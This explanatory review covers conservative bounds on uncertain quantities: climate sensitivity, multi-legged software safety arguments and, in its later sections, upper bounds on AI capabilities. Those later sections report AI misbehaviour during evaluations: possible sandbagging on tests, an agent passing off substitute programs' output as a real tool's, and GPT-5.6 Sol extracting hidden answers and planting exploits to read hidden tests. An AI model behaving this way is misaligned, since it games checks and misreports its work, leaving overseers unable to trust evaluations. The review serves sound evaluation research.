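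According to Lewis's *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025), a 2024 opinion piece by Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest challenged several parts of the reanalysis and questioned whether the uncertainty had really narrowed since 2020. Lewis replied in the same journal, in *Comment on “Opinion”* (2025), that he had not used the historical record to rule out a high sensitivity and that the errors he corrected were real. His statistical corrections make little difference once all the lines of evidence are combined, so the dispute is mainly about the inputs.

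### The ice age and the upper end

*Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) showed how much the ice-age evidence depends on which temperature reconstruction an analyst uses. Marvel and Webb, who had co-written the 2020 assessment, compared its inputs with those of Tierney and colleagues, using the same simple model and prior for both. Tierney and colleagues had published a new temperature reconstruction in 2020.

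| Ice-age inputs | Cooling (K) | Forcing (W/m²) | 90% range for S (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues | 5.0, with a 95% range of 3.0–7.0 | −8.43 | 1.17–3.69 |
| Tierney and colleagues | 6.1, with a 95% range of 5.7–6.5 | −6.8 | 2.61–4.72 |

The second set of inputs raises the upper end by about 1 K. The two estimates of the cooling are consistent, differing by only about one standard uncertainty. But inverse-variance weighting would give the newer one about 96% of the weight because its stated uncertainty is much smaller. Marvel and Webb warn that the newer estimate may be too cold and its uncertainty too small, because it relied on a single climate model.

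The ranges in the table also assume that feedbacks were the same in the ice age as they are now. According to the 2020 assessment, they probably limited the cooling more than today's feedbacks would have. Applying the assessment's central correction to the central values raises the sensitivity from 2.4 to 2.8 K with the older inputs, and from 3.6 to 4.9 K with the newer ones. So the strongest evidence against a high sensitivity is weaker if the ice age was colder than the assessment assumed.

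Marvel and Webb recommend that future assessors combine published reconstructions using a method that estimates the unexplained variation between studies, which is much like the dark uncertainty in measurements of G. They also recommend comparing several models for interpreting the evidence and collecting experts' priors openly.

### The IPCC's range

In its 2021 report, the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4.0 K (Karlsen, 2023) and gave a 90% range of 2.0–5.0 K. The table compares these upper limits with those from the other analyses.

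| Estimate | Central value (K) | Top of 66% range (K) | Top of 90% range (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, baseline | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2022 reanalysis, original inputs | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.05 |
| 2022 reanalysis, revised inputs | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The close match between the IPCC's range and that of the 2020 assessment only weakly confirms either, because the IPCC relied heavily on the assessment and cited it more than twenty times in the relevant chapter. The IPCC judged its confidence by how well each line of evidence separately supported the range, rather than adopting the assessment's formal multiplication of likelihoods. Marvel and Webb explain that it expressed only "medium confidence" in the upper end of the range because the lines did not all support the same upper limit.

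This approach narrows the range less than multiplication would, but it relies less on the lines of evidence being independent or on the exact shape of their tails. The IPCC has not published another full assessment since, so 2.5–4.0 K is still its likely range in 2026.

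## Combining several arguments for one safety claim

Climate scientists could multiply their lines of evidence because each one gave a likelihood for the same quantity. Engineers who want to show that a system is safe often have less comparable kinds of evidence. Suppose they claim that the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a reactor's shutdown software fails when it is needed, is at most 10⁻³. Testing gives a likelihood for this probability, but a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification and a record of careful development do not, so no single error formula can combine all three.

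*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes how British regulators faced this problem at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The plant's main protection system ran on software that was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure based on the development process and analysis of the program, and extensive testing later supported it. But it was never clear how confident the regulators were in the figure, or how confident they needed to be.

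### Argument legs and two kinds of doubt

An argument leg is one of several self-contained lines of evidence and reasoning that support the same safety claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes a leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. Confidence is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and doubt is the probability that it is false.

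Some doubt comes from the limits of the evidence. If the software handles 4,602 test demands without failing, and the assessor started with a flat prior, there is still a 1% chance that its failure probability is above 10⁻³. Further doubt comes from the leg's assumptions, for example that the test demands resemble real ones. Let a be the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

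total doubt ≤ a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 1%, the total is about 2%. Doubling the number of tests would cut a to 0.01%, but the total would only fall to 1.01%. More testing cannot remove doubt about the assumptions, just as averaging repeated readings cannot remove a systematic error.

A second leg with different assumptions may help. Suppose each leg proves the claim from its own assumptions, so the claim can be false only if both sets of assumptions are false. If each set has a 5% chance of being false and the two are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they are not independent, the chance that both are false is 5% multiplied by the chance that the second set is false when the first is. If the second set is false half the time when the first is, the result is 2.5%. If the two sets are always false together, the result is 5%, and the second leg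 adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence between the assumptions in different legs of an argument. If engineers discovered that their tests did not resemble real use, they might also doubt that they had written the right specification, because both mistakes suggest a poor understanding of the system. Engineers could try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but this may mean assuming less in each leg, which would then need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

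Evidence from one leg can also affect the other. A single failure in testing disproves a claim that the software has no faults, however good the proof appeared. The testing leg may still hold on its own, since one failure in 6,636 demands supports a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence.

When the evidence also leaves doubt, the combined doubt depends on how much remains when both legs' assumptions are true. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each of two testing legs has a 10% chance of false assumptions, and its evidence leaves 10% doubt even if they are true, so either leg alone leaves 19% doubt. Suppose the two legs' assumptions are independent. If having both sets of assumptions true leaves as much doubt as having only one, the combined doubt is 10.9%. If it removes all doubt, the combined doubt is 2.8%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood call this case perhaps unrealistically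 optimistic.

Combining a test with a proof can do better, because each makes up for a different weakness. With the same 10% figures, testing alone leaves 19% doubt and the proof alone leaves 10%. Together they leave 1.9% if their assumptions are independent. If the assumptions are always false together, the doubt is 10%, the same as with the proof alone.

### A network with a testing leg and a verification leg

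Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied such a pair in more detail. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of unknowns with arrows showing which ones directly affect the probabilities of others. It has six unknowns:

- the software's true probability of failure on demand
- whether the specification is correct
- whether the oracle, which judges whether each test output is right, is correct
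- the result of verifying the program against the specification
- the result of testing
- whether the assessor accepts the claim

A wrong specification makes the software more likely to be unreliable, and it may also make the oracle more likely to be wrong. The verification and test results both depend on the software's reliability, but the verification result also depends on the specification, and the test result on the oracle. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

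In one example, an assessor's doubt that the failure probability is below 10⁻³ is 12% after 4,602 tests without a failure, 12% after successful verification alone, and 4.5% after both. Multiplying the two separate doubts would give 1.4%, which is too low. The assessor's doubt was only about 20% before either piece of evidence, and multiplying counts this initial confidence twice.

The improvement to 4.5% also depends on the questionable assumption that the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%). These probabilities, which Littlewood and Wright list, make the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle negative, although they describe it as positive. The table shows the results of their formula for other degrees of association, keeping the chance of a wrong specification at 35% and of a wrong oracle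 at 50%.

| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the original example | 12.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
| 17.5%, if they are independent | 12.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 25%, if they tend to be wrong together | 12.0% | 12.9% | 9.1% |

The second leg still helps in the last row, but much less. In another of their examples, where the association is positive, verification alone leaves 12% doubt, testing alone 7.4%, and the two together 6.2%.

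### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can even reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's cases, an assessor is 99.6% confident in the claim before testing. After the software passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence falls to 66.8%.

The assessor expected that, if the specification was correct, the software would probably fail on about one demand in 2,500. That rate is good enough for the claim, but it should have produced about seven failures in the tests. Seeing none suggests that the oracle is missing them, which raises the chance that it is wrong from 0.6% to 47%. In this example, a wrong oracle usually comes with a wrong specification, and software written to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable. A similar effect occurs in Bovens and Hartmann's model of unreliable instruments when a second positive report suggests that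 the instrument is faulty.

Adding a second leg can also lower confidence, even when that leg would raise it on its own. In another case, confidence starts at 80.0%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. The assessor thinks that even a correct specification rarely leads to perfect software, and that imperfect software almost never passes verification against a correct specification. A pass is therefore about 118 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a correct one, and it raises the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong from very low to nearly 4%.

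Littlewood and Wright could not find a case in which adding helpful tests to helpful verification reduced confidence. They did find one in which the tests added almost nothing after successful verification. Testing alone raised confidence from 59% to 71%, but once verification had succeeded, 19,921 failure-free tests raised it only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

Littlewood and Wright searched for these cases by computer, and some of the assessors' beliefs are strange. In the second case, for example, the assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks that if it is wrong the software may fail on nearly every demand. They take no position on whether such reversals happen in real assessments, but the cases show that an assessor cannot assume that each successful leg will add confidence. The assessor needs to ask how likely the same success would be if the leg's assumptions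 were false.

### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

Littlewood and Wright's model needs 12 numbers from the assessor, many of them hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs fewer because the assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic result.

Bishop and colleagues developed the method to examine an informal argument from real safety cases. An assessor who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ might reason that it is safe to treat a failure probability below 10⁻³ as certain. But 99% confidence sets no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the software always fails if its failure probability is not below 10⁻⁵, so the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.01 + 0.00001, or roughly 1%, which is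 ten times higher than 10⁻³. To justify 10⁻³ without any testing, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴.

Even a few failure-free tests greatly improve the result. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. The tests rule out software that always fails, so the worst remaining case is software that fails about one time in 50, which is often enough to be dangerous but leaves a fair chance of passing.

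This gives a way to combine different kinds of argument. A proof or a good development record can justify the starting beliefs, and testing then updates them. But more testing can never bring the worst-case chance of failure below 0.0005 here, because the worst prior puts all 99% at exactly that value. The assessor can get below this limit by justifying some confidence that the software has no faults. If 50 of the 99 percentage points are for perfect software, 10,000 clean demands reduce the worst-case chance of failure to about 27 in a million. The worst prior then puts the other 49 points on software that fails about once in 8,000 demands, which would pass all the tests 28% of the time. The formula that Bishop and colleagues give for this case keeps those points at 0.0005, where software would pass less than 1% of the time, so its answer of about 3 in a million is too low.

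These results still assume that the tests are representative, that the oracle is perfect and that failures on different demands are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt independence. They add a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If this exceeds the ordinary failure probability, failures come in clusters, and a long run without failures may just mean that testing has not yet reached a cluster.

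In Salako and Zhao's first example, an assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. If the tests are independent, each success raises confidence towards certainty. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because a long run of successes starts to look like the result of tests that are too easy or an oracle that misses failures. Assuming independence is therefore too optimistic in this example, although Salako and Zhao find other conditions in which it does little harm.

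If the assessor gives some prior probability to the software being perfect, worst-case confidence no longer eventually falls as clean tests accumulate, but it does not reach certainty. It approaches θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ), where θ is the prior probability of perfection, φ is the prior probability that failures cluster, and b is the bound the assessor wants to support. With θ at 70%, φ at 10% and b at 10⁻⁴, the limit is 87.5%. To exceed this limit, the assessor needs another kind of evidence that can distinguish perfect software from software whose failures the tests never reveal.

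When perfection is not expected, a few failures can strengthen a safety claim, because a failure followed by a success rules out the possibility that every result simply repeats the one before. In Salako and Zhao's example of autonomous vehicles, confidence eventually falls if there are no fatal failures, but it can approach certainty if there are a few over a very large number of miles. However, each extra failure greatly increases the distance the vehicles must drive to support the claim.

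*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) again assumes independent demands but lets the assessor state beliefs about any number of ranges. It derives the lowest probability that the software will survive a given number of future demands, after any record of successes and failures. The worst prior puts all of each range's probability on a single point, either inside the range or at its edge.

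The formula shows how much a more detailed prior belief can raise the worst-case chance of survival. Suppose the software has passed 1,000 demands and must survive another 1,000. If the assessor states only 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0005, the worst-case chance of survival is 60.5%. If they can also defend a 50% probability that it is below 10⁻⁵, the worst-case chance rises to 84.4%. The prior that gives the worst case also depends on what is being predicted, so an assessor cannot calculate the worst-case chance of surviving 1,000 demands from the worst-case chance of one failure.

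### A channel that may be perfect

Many protection systems have two channels, either of which can shut down the plant. If each fails on one demand in a thousand, multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail on the same demand. That estimate is usually too low, because the demands that defeat one channel are often difficult for the other too.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which multiplication is safe. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, summarise the result. Channel A is complex and certain to have faults, while channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. For B, the assessor estimates the probability that it is not perfect instead of how often it fails. Then

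probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ (probability that A fails on a demand) × (probability that B is not perfect)

If both probabilities are known, A's failure on a randomly chosen demand is independent of whether B is perfect, because the choice of demand doesn't affect whether B has a fault. To allow for difficult demands, the result assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing can support the figure for A and verification the figure for B, so the two kinds of evidence no longer have to measure the same thing.

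In practice the assessor does not know either probability exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If B turns out worse than expected, the assessor may also have been too optimistic about A. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore look for bounds that hold whatever the link is. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻². The product is below 10⁻⁷ unless at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the product is below 10⁻⁷.

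The chance that the system fails on the next demand is a different quantity, and it may be far higher than 10⁻⁷. Its worst-case value depends on which other claims the assessor can defend.

| What the assessor adds to the two 95% beliefs | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Certainty that A's figure is at most 10⁻³ and B's at most 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Certainty that the mean of each belief is no higher than its 95% bound | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

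In the first row, both beliefs may be wrong together 5% of the time, in which case A always fails and B is never perfect. The second row follows from Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula. Their worked example gives 10⁻⁵ instead because one term is a hundred times too large.

They also examine the common habit of multiplying pessimistic figures to make up for possible dependence. This is justified if the assessor raises each mean by at least one standard deviation before multiplying. If the assessor can describe both beliefs in full, allowing for dependence may raise the estimated failure probability only slightly. In one example, the failure probability is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ if the beliefs are independent and at most 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ under any dependence.

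### Confidence in a whole safety case

A real safety case contains many claims that must all be true, as well as separate arguments, or legs, that can support the same claim. If 20 premises each have a 1% chance of being false, the union bound allows up to a 20% chance that at least one is false. Adding another leg may reduce the doubt.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to such cases, Assurance 2.0, relies less on a final probability than the methods above. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They recommend that assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, so that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Assessors can then attach probabilities to the evidence and carry them through the argument. They should also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might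 be wrong, and record any doubts they cannot resolve. Besides assigning a probability to a faulty oracle, as Littlewood and Wright would, Bloomfield and Rushby would have someone investigate the oracle and record the findings.

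## What a pessimistic bound on an AI model's capability is

The safety case for a reactor's shutdown software is based on the claim that the software rarely fails. AI developers often base theirs on the claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. Developers can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

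The evidence for an inability argument comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Underestimating a model's capability is the dangerous error, so a pessimistic bound is an upper limit on that capability.

### Scores, real tasks and help to people

The easiest quantity to measure is a model's score on a fixed set of questions. If a model answers 60% of a large set of cybersecurity questions correctly, it will probably answer about 60% of other questions from the same source correctly. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that real tasks do not come from a standard set, and a model may do much better at them than you would expect from its score.

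Another quantity is the model's success at a real task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. A third, often called uplift, is a person's chance of success with the model minus their chance without it. If novices complete a laboratory procedure 2% of the time using only the internet and 6% of the time when they also have the model, the uplift is 4 percentage points. The uplift could be the same whether the model scores 50% or 90% on a test of laboratory knowledge.

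Developers mostly base their danger thresholds on what a model can do in the real world and how much it helps people do harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In cybersecurity, one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention. Much of the evidence for these ratings is test scores, so someone has to judge from the scores what the model could do in the real world.

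### Why failure proves less than success

Breaking into a test computer shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the evaluators may not have brought out its full ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, further training and effort they use to bring it out. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brought out and what a more capable user could bring out. Unlike the error in a pressure gauge, which can go in either direction, the error from poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is.

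Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. In the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the buffer overflows in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

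Small shortfalls in elicitation can also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine features of a test each preserve 95% of a model's ability, only 63% remains. If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. They warn that this calculation assumes the features are independent, but a good scaffold might make up for a poor prompt. They also found that only 21% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the reasoning mode was switched on, so readers often cannot judge how large the gap might be.

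A success can mislead too. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and might find a test's answers there instead of working them out. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this contamination. When OpenAI removed more contamination from a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the score of an earlier model, o3, fell from 43%. The error is therefore one-sided only if evaluators have checked that the successes are genuine.

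### Can a failed test support an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations give lower bounds on capability but cannot give upper bounds. No principled method can show whether evaluators have brought out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task might succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of using it. A model that has only some of the skills for a dangerous task might also learn the rest from its prompt.

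One reply is that failure under strong elicitation is still evidence, and its weight depends on how often the test would miss the capability. Let p be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let m be the chance that a capable model fails the test. If an incapable model always fails, Bayes' theorem gives

probability that the model is capable, given that it failed = pm/(pm + 1 − p)

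GPT-4 Turbo's results give two rough values for m. The model eventually exploited every buffer overflow in the set, so all its earlier failures were misses. The original test missed 95% of what the model could do, and a single attempt with the new scaffold missed 29%. The table applies these two rates, and a much lower one, to a model whose ability is unknown.

| Miss rate of the test | Probability after failure, starting from 50% | Probability after failure, starting from 10% |
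|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48.7% | 9.5% |
| 29% | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |

Failing the original test is almost no evidence that a model lacks the capability, but failing a test that capable models fail only 5% of the time is strong evidence. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no failed test sets a hard limit on capability, but they go too far in claiming that failure is never strong evidence of inability. However, showing that a failure is strong evidence requires knowing how often capable models fail the test, which evaluators seldom know.

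Measuring a low miss rate would be difficult. To reduce the probability that a model is capable from 50% to 1%, a test would have to miss no more than about one capable model in 100. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 independent trials on capable models with no misses. Nobody has 300 different models known to be able to help make a biological weapon, so evaluators have to use miss rates measured on harmless tasks and assume that they also apply to dangerous ones.

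Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse, because that risk depends only on what attackers can get a model to do. Evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at getting the model to do these things. They can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it for the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone steals them. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but may not match a state with large resources and secret expertise.

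The reply is weaker for a model that might cause harm by acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that human testers missed. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The miss rate would then depend on the model's behaviour as well as the evaluators' skill. Some researchers propose extra training to force such a model to show its ability, but Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only where people can supply examples of success.

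### Five methods and their errors

Evaluators have several ways of measuring capability, and each has its own main source of error.

| Method | What it measures directly | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and reasoning | The questions may be a poor guide to the real task |
| Agent tasks | Completing a task with tools | Poor scaffolds, technical faults or cheating distort the result |
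| Expert probing | What specialists can get from the model | Experts have little time and may not try the right things |
| Controlled trials with people | Uplift on a simulated task | Few participants, short trials and simplified tasks |
| Extrapolation from earlier models | Expected capability, given past progress | The new model may depart from the trend |

Two question sets on similar skills can suggest different conclusions. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's score of 42%. Neither set shows whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory.

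The statistical interval around a score does not cover these errors. OpenAI calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. If the model fails every attempt, every resampled score is zero and the interval has no width. OpenAI warns that the method can understate the uncertainty in very small sets of problems, particularly when scores are near 0% or 100%.

Technical faults can make a model look less capable than it is in any test that relies on tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. During part of the testing, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and instead answered after about 15 seconds. It then scored lower than o3 on questions selected from two tests. In another task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the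 tool's. A more persistent user might have got the tool working.

Experts can try things that no fixed test includes. OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that some of its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced user by months. These are opinions about uplift based on 21 to 35 hours of testing in total, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

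A controlled trial measures uplift more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists one such trial. In that trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

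Groups this small cannot give a tight upper bound. If all nine people in a group failed at a task, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be 28%, because at that rate nine failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The bound would also apply only to similar people doing the same task for the same time, and drafting a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

Extrapolation lets evaluators use what they already know about similar models. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, had concluded that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement of this kind, partly because its measured ability fitted the trend. Barnett and Thiergart object that a dangerous ability need not develop gradually. It may appear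 at the same time as the simpler abilities meant to give warning, or a new elicitation method may improve both at once.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: three answers from one set of tests

METR often summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task at which it estimates the model succeeds half the time. It tests the model on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people need to complete them. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

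In June, METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

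| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

The scoring rule matters so much because the horizon depends on whether the model succeeds more or less than half the time on long tasks. Suppose it makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 67% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The estimated horizon would be below 16 hours under METR's rule and above 16 hours under the other two.

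If an evaluator used the upper end of the first interval, 40 hours, as a pessimistic bound, it would still be below both of the other estimates. Sampling error is therefore a smaller problem here than the choice of scoring rule. Using the highest estimate would be cautious, but it treats stealing an answer as the ability to work one out. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's capability, because a model that cheats might have been able to finish the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

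Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not fully automate AI research. This judgement may well be right, but METR did not state a probability that it is wrong.

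### Rating a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear

Developers must decide which safeguards a model needs even when their measurements are this uncertain. One cautious rule is to treat a model as having a dangerous capability unless the evidence rules it out. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Then, if the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

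OpenAI followed this rule when it rated ChatGPT agent High in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. But earlier models had been close to the threshold, and this one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several seemingly minor increases could together push a model past the threshold. It also described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do.

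Because of the rating, OpenAI made the agent refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon and sent potentially unsafe ones to experts for review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) states that the company applied its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help that called for them. By 2026, OpenAI no longer needed this caution for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biological research. It reported that the model's evaluations had met the High threshold.

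A High rating also implies an upper limit, because it places the model below Critical. In biology, part of the evidence for this limit was that outside experts tried to use ChatGPT agent to design new biological threats and rated none of their attempts as Critical. The rating was therefore cautious about the High threshold, but it still relied partly on failed attempts to reach the Critical threshold.

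OpenAI applied the same caution to the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, within days of strong results in internal tests, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent for risky actions.

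On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the Critical rating when the model was released as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

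The precaution proved justified and gave OpenAI 25 days to tighten its controls before it confirmed the danger. But one case cannot show how often such ratings are right. Testing can also confirm that a model has a capability without being able to rule it out. If Astra had lacked the capability, further failures would only have made Critical less likely, and OpenAI would have had to choose when to stop testing. Biological capabilities are even harder to confirm, because the decisive demonstration would be a novice making a weapon.

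No developer states a coverage probability for ratings like these, so they resemble margins set by judgement more than statistical limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and scored all of them below 25% on how well they defined the risk they would accept. They also recommend adding a safety margin to thresholds, because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

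### Judging that a threshold has not been reached

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known types of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new types. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

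Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for two reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

The argument from weaknesses is the stronger of the two if each missing skill is essential. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this approach a bottleneck assessment. The Forum, an industry body, says that developers can show that the risk is low if an essential step would remain too difficult even if many people had the model. High scores on other skills would not make up for the missing one. But a user could remove the obstacle by supplying the missing skill or by bringing it out of the model with a better scaffold. The CB-2 threshold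 concerns well-resourced teams, the users most likely to manage this.

In its review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the CB-2 judgement relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as it knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026. Human evaluations can come closer to the real task, but their cost limits how many people take part and how long they spend with each model.

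Comparing a model with an earlier one takes less work, and Anthropic had done it before. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic judged that model to be below the thresholds Mythos had not passed because the two models had similar abilities. However, small differences accumulate if each model is compared only with the one before. Ten successive improvements of 5% make a model 63% better than the first. OpenAI cited this kind of accumulation as the reason for its caution over ChatGPT agent. Developers can limit the problem by comparing every new model with the one they originally tested in depth, and by repeating the full tests once the total difference becomes large.

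## Whether independent evaluations can tighten the bound before deployment

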